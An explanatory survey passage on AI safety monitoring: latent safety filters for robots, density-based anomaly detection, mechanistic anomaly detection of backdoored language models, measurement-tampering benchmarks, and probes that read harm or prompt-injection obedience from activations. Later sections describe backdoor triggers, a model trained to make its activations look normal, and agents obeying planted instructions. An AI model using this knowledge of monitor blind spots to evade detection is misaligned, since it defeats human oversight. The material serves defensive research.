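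The researchers recorded 4,000 drives with random steering and trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared together. They then started the vehicle cool and stationary inside the hot area. The filter that used infrared made it accelerate out before it overheated. The colour-only filter made it stop where it was.

Burnt vehicles appear only outside the hot area, so the colour-only filter treats leaving as dangerous and staying as safe. The vehicle overheats, but the filter never registers a failure. A memory of earlier images could show how long the vehicle has been in the hot area, but not how hot it was at the start, which varied at random in the training data.

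### Twenty trials with a pan of wax

In the hardware experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. A colour camera and an infrared camera on the robot's wrist filmed the pan. The researchers recorded 180 trajectories in which a person operated the arm remotely and could move the pan only up and down. A program labelled a moment as a failure if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image was above 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C.

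Kim and colleagues trained three world models on these recordings and built a filter on each. The first model received colour images and learned to reconstruct them. The second received and reconstructed both colour and infrared images. The third received only colour images but learned to reconstruct both kinds, so the robot needed no infrared camera after training. The ordinary controller left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could save the wax. Each filter ran 20 times.

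| Images received | Images reconstructed in training | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 (15%) | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 (100%) | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 20 (100%) | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

All three filters learned from the same infrared labels. The colour-only filter had a category for overheating and correct examples of it, so it failed because it merged different states, not because of how they were labelled.

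### How much an image reveals about safety

To find such problems before a robot is in use, Kim and colleagues propose a test based on mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

X is the image and Y is whether the wax has overheated. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Subtracting H(Y | X) from H(Y) and dividing by H(Y) gives a score from 0, if the image provides no information about Y, to 1, if it fully determines Y. The exact score is hard to compute, so the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the encoder's output, and use its errors to calculate a lower bound.

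| Images | Mutual information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe cases and the accuracy on overheated ones. Suppose one image in ten shows overheated wax, and a probe gives a 10 per cent chance of overheating for every image. If any chance below 50 per cent counts as "safe", the probe is 90 per cent accurate. Its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and its mutual information score is 0, because the uncertainty is 0.47 bits both before and after the probe's prediction.

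Plain accuracy therefore makes colour images look far more useful than they are. On the wax, balanced accuracy would have shown their weakness nearly as well as mutual information, since their score of 0.626 is not far above the chance level of 0.5. In the simulation, colour images looked better on balanced accuracy (0.738) than on mutual information (0.182).

The hardware scores come from little data, since the researchers used only a tenth of 40 trajectories for the final evaluation. A low score can also mean that the information is present but in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect. More importantly, the test needs correct labels, which here came from the infrared camera, so it can show that colour images are a poor guide to temperature only if somebody has already measured the temperature.

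### Why the fallback left the pan on the hotplate

A filter must also predict the result of each action. Kim and colleagues gave the world models three frames of a real recording and had them predict the next 16 steps from the robot's actions alone. The colour-only model correctly predicted whether the outcome would be safe 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent for the model with infrared. Most of the colour-only model's errors were false alarms. In 14.9 per cent of all cases it predicted failure when the real outcome was safe, and in 1.8 per cent it missed a real failure.

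The filter appears cautious from those numbers, but it might still fail to protect the wax. In one recording where the robot lifts the pan, the colour-only model correctly predicted the changing view but also predicted that the lift would end in failure. If lifting and waiting both seem to end in failure, lifting has no advantage in the value equation that would lead the fallback policy to choose it.

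A model can predict well on average and still control badly because its accuracy is measured over all the recorded situations, about nine in ten of which ended safely. The fallback, however, depends on comparing actions in the few situations where the filter has to step in. On average, the colour-only filter stepped in well before the wax reached the limit, but its fallback then left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials.

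### What infrared training taught the robot

The model that received colour images but also reconstructed infrared ones had a mutual information score of 0.15, no better than the colour-only model, because extra training can't add temperature information to a colour image. It predicted future safety better, though, with an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the colour-only model and 0.986 for the model that received both kinds of image.

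Lifting the pan is the safer action whether the wax is cool or close to the limit. A description that merges the two states can therefore support the right fallback, as long as the world model has learned that lifting cools the wax. But when to lift depends on the wax's temperature, which the colour images don't show. Assuming infrared brightness rises evenly over the camera's range of 57 to 77°C, the filter with an infrared camera took over at about 71°C, give or take 1.5 degrees, and the filter trained with infrared but running on colour took over at about 67°C, give or take 4. The second filter would often stop a user from heating the wax to 70°C.

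Kim and colleagues can't tell whether the gain came from better latent states or better predictions of how those states change. Even with 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lift rate runs from 80 to 100 per cent. The researchers also tested the best-performing version saved during each training run.

The researchers also had to know in advance that temperature mattered in order to mount the infrared camera, set the limit and label the recordings by it. If people had labelled the colour images by eye, "overheated" would have meant "visibly melted", and the filter would have learned to prevent visible melting instead.

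### A bottle that might be empty

In a second hardware task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Colour images show a spill clearly once it happens (their mutual information score was 0.962), but they don't show beforehand whether there is rice in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

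Here Kim and colleagues kept the world model the same and changed the threshold at which the filter steps in. They used conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from past cases so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. They used the 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the filter would let through at most about 12 per cent of the movements that cause a spill. This put the threshold at a predicted spill chance of 2 per cent for the colour-only model and 24 per cent for the model with touch.

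In new trials, both filters let 14 per cent of full bottles spill. With empty bottles, which are harmless to tilt, the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18 per cent. Calibration controlled the rate of missed spills for both filters, but it caused more false alarms with the colour-only filter.

### Unfamiliar states and wrong predictions

World models also make mistakes in situations that their training data did not cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a model that predicts a car will jump to a safe place when it drives into a region missing from the recordings. Their filter, UNISafe, has several networks predict the next latent state and counts strong disagreement among them as a failure. In a simulated task where a robot had to pull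 the middle block out of a stack, failures fell from 30 per cent with an ordinary latent filter to 20 per cent with UNISafe, while unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 per cent. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises this approach as sometimes too conservative, because it keeps robots out of unfamiliar places that are safe.

The networks can also agree and be wrong. Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) drove a simulated car onto a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement barely changed, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next image. As the gap grows, their filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst value among them. With this filter, the car avoided the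 obstacle. On a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin with delayed images, the filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best rival. The method reacts to errors after they appear and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

None of this would supply the missing temperature. A pan on a hotplate is a familiar sight, so the networks' predictions are unlikely to differ much. If overheating doesn't change the image, the predicted and encoded latent states can match while the wax burns.

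Other work improves the later parts of the filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that adjusts the robot's actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly to the fallback, which raised safe completions of a real task from 38 to 80 per cent. They assume that the observation alone can identify a failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with an example image while the robot is running. The filter measures similarity in the latent space, so a picture of overheated wax helps only if its latent state differs from that of safe wax.

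### When no monitor can help

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove that for some systems, improving the parts after the encoder cannot make the filter work. In a simplified version, one visible quantity stays at 0, and safety equals 1 minus a hidden quantity. The hidden quantity stays at 0 in one run, but in another it starts at 0.01 and doubles every second, so the system is unsafe within seven seconds. The latent states and actions are identical in both runs, and the world model predicts them without error. A monitor that receives only the latent states and actions, even with a complete history, must therefore give the same verdict on both runs.

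The proof requires that the latent state contain no information about the hidden quantity, that the quantity grow by itself, and that it reduce safety without limit as it grows. If the quantity decays, or the harm it can do is limited, a fixed safety margin may be enough. Wax can't get hotter than the hotplate, so a margin exists in principle, but it might be so wide that it keeps the pan off the hotplate entirely.

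The paper also gives a physical example, a cart that balances a pole on a track. The encoder records the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, but nothing about the cart. In two runs with identical latent states, the carts left opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.

### A block that was in the image

Sometimes the camera captures the danger but the encoder discards it. World models learn mainly to predict, so they can drop details that hardly help prediction, much as descriptions based on reward dropped the vase. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this with a ball moving through a simulated maze that contained a clearly visible block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the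 other.

They compared three sources for the filter's latent state, each with a threshold set to accept about 2 per cent of all dangerous pushes.

| Source of the latent state | Pairs told apart | Dangerous pushes accepted, block only | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
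| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2 per cent target, even though the one in the top row could not detect the block. The target covers every kind of collision, and most collisions evidently involved walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position. A filter can therefore have an acceptable overall error rate while missing one type of harm far more often than the rest.

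Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little, perhaps because the same latent state still had to serve prediction, whereas the separate encoder was used only for safety. The separate encoder allowed somewhat more wall contacts when the robot's planner was in control (6 per cent of episodes, against 1 per cent or fewer with the other two), and the researchers have tried it in only one environment. It uses the same images as the world model, so it can recover information about a block that the world model discarded, but colour images of wax would still give it no measurement of the temperature.

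## Image anomaly detectors and the choice of coordinates

The filters for the wax and the maze learned from examples that people had labelled as failures. An anomaly detector needs no such labels. It learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags unusual ones, so it could in principle catch a harm nobody had thought of. But whether an input counts as unusual can depend on the units someone chose to record it in.

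### House numbers that passed as normal

Many detectors measure how usual an input is by its probability density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. If 4 per cent of a sensor's readings fall in an interval 0.02 wide, the average density there is 0.04/0.02 = 2. In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested learning the density p(x) of the training data and distrusting any new input x whose density is below a threshold. A designer might set the threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary inputs pass.

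By 2018, neural networks could learn densities for whole images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one such network, Glow, on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They ran a similar test with pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the results in bits per dimension, a logarithmic scale on which a lower number means a higher density.

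| Network trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | New FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The network assigned higher probability density to the images of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it had learned from. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, and an image in either collection has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap was about 3,300 bits per image. The density of a typical house-number image was therefore about 2^3300 times that of a typical photograph. A detector that flags images with low density would not flag the house numbers.

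Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other types of network, and in Glow networks trained on faces and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. But a network trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density. For a simplified version of Glow, they could explain the gap by the amount of variation in each set of images and the curvature of the learned density. They cautioned against using such densities to detect unfamiliar inputs until they were better understood.

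### The same readings in other units

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem would remain even if a network learned the density without any error. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and computing power, a detector should classify an input the same way after any continuous and reversible change in how the input is recorded. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after conversion to another file format, and they think that whether an input is anomalous should likewise not depend on the form it is recorded in.

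Density doesn't obey this principle. If someone records x as z = f(x), the new density is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is how fast z changes as x changes. (For inputs made of several numbers, the Jacobian determinant, which measures the local change in volume, replaces f′.) Density falls wherever f spreads points apart and rises wherever f squeezes them together.

Suppose a sensor's readings x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so low readings are rare. One engineer logs x, another logs x² and a third logs x⁴. Such choices are fairly common, since electrical power rises with the square of voltage and the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature.

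| Recorded as | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Readings flagged at a 5 per cent alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | No reading stands out |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x above 0.97 |

The detector raises as many alarms with x⁴ as with x, but at the opposite end of the scale. Readings with x between 0.09 and 0.11 make up 0.4 per cent of the total in either coordinate, and those with x between 0.89 and 0.91 make up 3.6 per cent. But the fourth power narrows the lower interval from a width of 0.02 to about 0.00008 and widens the upper one to about 0.058. Dividing each share by its new width gives a density of about 50 for the lower interval and 0.62 for the upper.

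Squaring makes the density flat because x² is the cumulative distribution function of these readings, the share of them at or below x. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the cumulative distribution function flattens any one-dimensional density, and that, under weak assumptions, a version that handles the coordinates in sequence does the same in higher dimensions. Every point in the new units has the same density, so none is more unusual than any other by that measure.

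They also show how to produce whatever ranking one likes. Choose a score s(x) that never falls below some positive minimum, and record the readings as

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

The density in the new units is then exactly s(x). For the score 1/(2x²), the integrand is 2t × 2t² = 4t³, so f(x) is x⁴, which gives the last row of the table. For an image, re-recording one of its thousands of numbers in this way is enough.

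This is a failure of weighting. The three logs differ in how much space they give each reading, just as numbering the cells of the U-shaped corridor and mapping them gave different distances between the same two ends. A better sensor would make no difference, because all three logs already keep every reading distinct, and x can be recovered from x⁴.

Le Lan and Dinh built an image to show this with ordinary pixels. Nearly all of its 15,625 pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a thousand small cells of colour. About one pixel in a thousand is white, all in one cell, so white has about the same density as any particular black. About one in ten thousand is a certain dark grey, also in one cell, with a tenth of that density. To the eye, the white pixels stand out and the grey is nearly invisible, but a detector using the exact density would flag only the grey.

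### Typicality tests

A common reply is that low density was the wrong test. In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be very untypical. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent numbers, each following a standard bell curve, the density would be highest where all of them are zero, yet almost every sample would lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from that point. A typicality test therefore compares an input's log-density with the average log-density of ordinary data and flags the input if the two differ by more than a threshold ε in either direction.

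This test does somewhat better on the sensor readings. In the original units, 0.1 differs from the average by 1.80 and 0.9 by 0.39, so 0.1 looks odd. It still looks odd in the fourth-power units, where the differences are 3.61 and 0.79. With x², though, every reading matches the average exactly, so the test can't flag any of them.

Another reversible change of coordinates gives the opposite result. It starts from x² and stretches the scale tenfold only for the 5 per cent of readings nearest 0.9. The density is now 0.1 there and 1 everywhere else. The log density of readings near 0.9 differs from the average by 2.19, and that of the reading of 0.1 by only 0.12, so both the typicality test and the density threshold flag 0.9. Le Lan and Dinh use a construction of this kind to make both tests reject a group of true inliers.

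Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't help either. Some methods learn a description in which the training data follow a standard bell curve. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a reversible change can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They flatten the distribution, rotate a small region until the two points trade places, and then undo the flattening.

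Typicality tests can still work in the units people actually use. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from one on benchmarks that include the house numbers. But the test itself provides no way to check whether the units suit it.

### Unusual compared with what?

An obvious objection to the invariance principle is that perhaps no input is anomalous in itself, only for some purpose or against some background. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) describes anomalies as points that are not concentrated, and concentration has to be measured relative to a reference, such as length or volume in particular units.

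*Anomaly testing* (Theiler, 2018) gives anomalies their own density u(x), so the best evidence that x is an anomaly is the ratio of u(x) to the background density p(x). If u is the same everywhere, this ratio is largest where p is smallest. A designer who flags low-density points therefore assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. Theiler calls the supposed advantage of making "no assumptions" spurious, because the designer still makes this assumption but loses the chance to change it.

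On this view, the engineers who log x and x⁴ disagree because they have made different assumptions about how anomalies are spread. Anomalies spread evenly over x are not spread evenly over x⁴, where their density is 250 at the reading x = 0.1 and 0.343 at x = 0.9. Dividing the readings' densities by these gives 50/250 = 0.2 and 0.62/0.343 = 1.8, the same as in the original units. If the engineers convert the anomaly density along with the data, the ranking no longer depends on the units.

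The objection is correct that density can't define an anomaly by itself, but Le Lan and Dinh reach the same conclusion and recommend density ratios for this reason, so it doesn't really count against them. Their principle is best read as a check for hidden assumptions, since a detector contains one if its output changes with the units.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't carry over directly to digital images, which consist of whole numbers, because relabelling a finite set of possibilities doesn't change their probabilities. They note, though, that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same possibility, which for text includes deciding how to cut it into words. Their theorems also show only that bad units can make a detector fail even when its density is perfect, not that pixel units caused the result with the house numbers. A rival account, which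 assumes that ordinary and anomalous images never overlap, attributes that result to errors in what the networks learned.

Deciding which anomalies matter also requires a purpose. Theiler treats anomaly detection as triage, in which the detector passes a manageable number of odd cases to experts, who decide which are meaningful. A harm that is common in the training data would never reach the experts.

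### Pretrained features

The most popular remedy is to measure density in a representation other than pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, confirmed that a modern diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. They then passed the images through an encoder, a network already trained to recognise objects, and learned the density of its output. In this representation, the house numbers had the lower density, as they should.

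They then tested the method on ImageNet with four sets of unfamiliar images, using three encoders that each represent an image as 768 numbers. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Encoder | Density, average of four sets | Nearest neighbours, average of four sets | Density, plants only |
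|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.414 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.993 |

The nearest-neighbour method measures how far an image is from similar training images, without estimating a density. With each encoder, it scored almost the same as the density method, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between these two detectors. On photographs of plants, the density method did worse than guessing with MAE and was nearly perfect with DINOv2.

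Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent". They prove that ranking inputs by density gives the best possible AUROC if anomalies are spread evenly over the space the designer has chosen, which makes a usually hidden assumption explicit. In practice, the result depends on which images count as normal. With features from an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, their detector separated CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100 with a score of 0.869. With CIFAR-100 as the normal set, the score was 0.731.

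Encoders bring back the danger of merging different inputs because they are not reversible. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and a detector that used its features scored 0.537. To measure the error that no detector using a model's features could remove, they also trained a classifier on the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images. On a hard test set, this error was above 5 per cent even for the largest model they tried.

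Weighting causes much of the remaining error. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ordinary images from a given set of anomalies, detection scores rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of anomalies worsened detection of others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing which anomalies the detector will face.

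Their wider criticism is that these detectors measure whether features are far from the training features, or whether a classifier is unsure of its label, when the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. Density estimates have the same defect, and making them more accurate can even make detection worse. Suppose ordinary readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2. The true density of ordinary readings gives −2 and +2 the same anomaly score, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives higher readings higher anomaly scores and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC for these two curves. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with ImageNet features, where detection steadily improved as they made the density model worse.

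### Declaring what anomalies look like

Using a ratio of two densities addresses the user's question more directly, but someone has to supply the second density. One option is the distribution implied by an image compressor. Simple images compress well, so dividing by this density removes the part of an image's score that comes from its simplicity. Theiler describes a more specific case, the search for plumes of unknown gas. Analysts don't know which chemical they are looking for, but they know that gases usually absorb light at only a few wavelengths, so they look for anomalies with that pattern.

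Another option is to train the detector on sample anomalies. Li and colleagues taught a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third category. It then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A related method trains a network to be unsure about sample anomalies, but this lowered the network's accuracy on noisy or altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. Training on samples works to the extent that they describe anomalies correctly, but the original aim was to catch harms that nobody could describe.

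### The diamond and the cameras

Even with the right features, these detectors look for unusual inputs, and some harms come with perfectly ordinary ones. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2022, imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures are identical. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model has worked out but does not report.)

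ARC proposes looking at why the model produces its prediction. People first collect cases in which nobody could have tampered with anything, and find an explanation of how the model arrives at a picture of a diamond in those cases. The explanation is roughly that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. People then check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture in a new case. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture is the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

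Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, ARC's proposal would not flag a strange input that the model handles in its normal way, but it would flag an ordinary input that the model handles abnormally. The proposal depends on a precise notion of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. ARC suggested that researchers practise on backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model to make it misbehave, because researchers who plant a backdoor know exactly when the abnormal mechanism is at work.

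*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses "mechanistic" in another sense, to refer to causal relations in the data. It uses a causal graph to distinguish a faulty reading from a real change in how one quantity affects another, without looking inside a model.

### Tests of tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a computer program. A short piece of code creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber each take a few actions. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, earlier code has rigged the shine and description measurements, and the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still indicate a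 diamond.

A monitor that received only the three measurements would treat this theft and a safe vault as the same state. But the code differs between the two cases, and a model that reads the code and predicts the measurements accurately may well represent that difference internally. The task is to extract this information from the model, using a trusted set of simple cases without tampering and a larger untrusted set in which thefts are unlabeled.

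Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a model trained on the true answers. One of them learns to recognise signs of tampering from cases where the measurements disagree, which often means that tampering has partly failed. It also did best on a set of stories about AIs that try to fool an auditor, but was far from perfect. On computer functions that pass their tests without being correct, the simple baselines did better than the new techniques. The best results therefore came from the diamond programs, which Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic dataset. They consider the functions the closest to a problem that developers will soon face.

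### Which internal features work

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many descriptions of a model's internal processing in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The anomaly detectors learned from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out Bob questions among harder ones. In the original version of the task, a detector could succeed just by recognizing that the name wasn't Alice, so the researchers made the task harder by using 32 names and testing the detectors on names that weren't in their training data.

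The table shows selected average AUROC scores. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average trusted example, adjusted for how much trusted examples vary in each direction.

| Internal description | Score used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (the numbers inside the model) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Estimated effect of each part on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
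| Features from a sparse autoencoder | Number never active in trusted examples | – | 0.737 |
| Activations after a reversible transformation | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Activations after a reversible transformation | Density | – | 0.581 |

No detector worked on every model and task. For Llama, the best detector scored 1.000 on addition but 0.581 on questions about city populations, even though the model had learned to answer the population questions differently for Bob. Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors based on the effect of each part were worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than guessing on tasks where the activation-based detectors did not.

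The last two rows use the same information and differ only in how they score it. On addition, the gap was 0.994 for distance and 0.475 for density. This seems to repeat the pattern in the sensor readings, but the comparison between the two scores is imperfect because Johnston and colleagues learned the density from the original model and fitted the distance to the trusted examples.

The strongest recent results come from leaving activations out. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same weights as its behaviour on trusted inputs. Their method has four steps:

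1. Collect a small set of trusted examples.
2. Make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights.
3. Record how the model's error changes from copy to copy, on each trusted example and on the new input. The new input has no label, so the original model's own answer serves as the correct one.
4. Flag the new input if its errors don't rise and fall with those of the trusted examples.

If the model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damage to the part that detects wings will hurt its performance on all ordinary aeroplane images at once. If it labels an image an aeroplane only because of a hidden trigger, different changes to the model will affect that label.

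In one test, a language model was helpful unless a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied with an insult. Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.554, barely better than guessing, the best of the four activation-based detectors scored 0.761, and the new method scored 0.982. The new method also worked on a model that the researchers had trained to make its activations look normal. On simple triggers that the model had learned well, activation-based detectors worked nearly as well as the new method.

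The new method needs much more computation, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less demanding activation-based monitor first and checking only the cases it flags. But that monitor might not flag an input like the software engineer's, which would then never get the second check. The new method also depends on a choice of coordinates, because it keeps the altered copies close to the original by penalising changes to every weight equally. A network's weights can often be rescaled without changing any of its outputs, but doing so could still change the scores. The researchers found that performance was stable over a reasonable range of settings, but they did not test rescaled weights.

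The trusted examples matter more, because people have to be confident that the model reached its answers in them by acceptable means, which is harder to check than whether the answers are right. Detection declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted examples contained the trigger. But if a model does harm through the same internal mechanism as its ordinary work, its errors will rise and fall with those of the trusted examples, and the method will classify it as normal.

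## Probes that read harm from a language model's activations

A developer who knows which harm to look for, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, can label examples of it instead of relying on an anomaly detector. The developer then uses the examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations. Probes add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and Google DeepMind already uses some on Gemini. In tests on new data, though, some probes have detected nearly all the harm and others almost none. Much of the difference seems to come from their training examples.

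### What a linear probe does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. A probe therefore reduces thousands of numbers to one, which makes it a very coarse state abstraction.

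Training adjusts the probe's weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The usual measure of success is again AUROC, here the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one.

Suppose the activations contain only two numbers. The first is 1 if a text asks for something harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 3 if the text is a "how to" question and 0 if it isn't. All the harmful training examples happen to be "how to" questions, at (1, 3), and all the harmless ones are plain statements, at (0, 0). A support vector machine, a common way to train such a classifier, puts the boundary halfway between the two groups, with weights of 1 and 3 and a threshold of 5 (leaving out σ, which doesn't affect the ranking).

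| Text | Activations | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful "how to" question | (1, 3) | 10 | Yes |
| Harmless statement | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Harmless "how to" question | (0, 3) | 9 | Yes |
| Harmful request in another form | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

The probe correctly classifies both kinds of text in its training data but misclassifies both new kinds. The first activation alone is enough to classify all four correctly, but the probe's weights define a direction that mostly follows phrasing. If the developer adds the last two rows to the training data, the same method gives harm a weight of 1 and phrasing a weight of 0.

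### One agent, two sets of training examples

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows the same effect in a real model. Agents that read emails and web pages sometimes obey instructions that an attacker has planted there. Sinha recorded Qwen2.5-7B on simulated office tasks. Of the 280 cases, 40 had no planted instruction and 240 had one, which the agent obeyed 141 times and ignored 99 times.

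Sinha first trained a simple probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the rest, but the probe mostly learned to detect planted instructions. It perfectly distinguished cases where the agent ignored a planted instruction from cases without one (AUROC 1.000), although the agent had done nothing wrong in either. It was poor at predicting, before the agent acted, whether the agent would obey a planted instruction (AUROC 0.672).

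Sinha then trained probes only on cases with a planted instruction, so they could no longer score well by detecting whether one was present. The same type of probe predicted obedience with an AUROC of 0.763, and a logistic probe, which learns its weights more flexibly, reached 0.853. A classifier that counted words in the visible text reached 0.855, so the activations gave no advantage. On office tasks that neither of these last two classifiers had seen, their scores fell to 0.795 and 0.780 respectively.

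Probes trained on other models with the first, mixed set of examples learned different things. The OLMo-2 probe detected both whether an instruction was present and whether the agent obeyed it. The Mistral probe predicted obedience but ranked cases with an ignored instruction below cases with no instruction. A developer therefore can't tell from the labels alone which concept a probe will learn.

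### Bread recipes and Python processes

The best-known evidence against probes comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025). *False Sense of Security* tested probes on seven models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one published collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and was over 98 per cent accurate on other prompts from the same collections.

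The probes then classified prompts from collections that were not in their training data. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two new sets of harmful prompts and by 4 to 21 points on a new set of harmless prompts. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma 3 27B classified none of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench collection as harmful.

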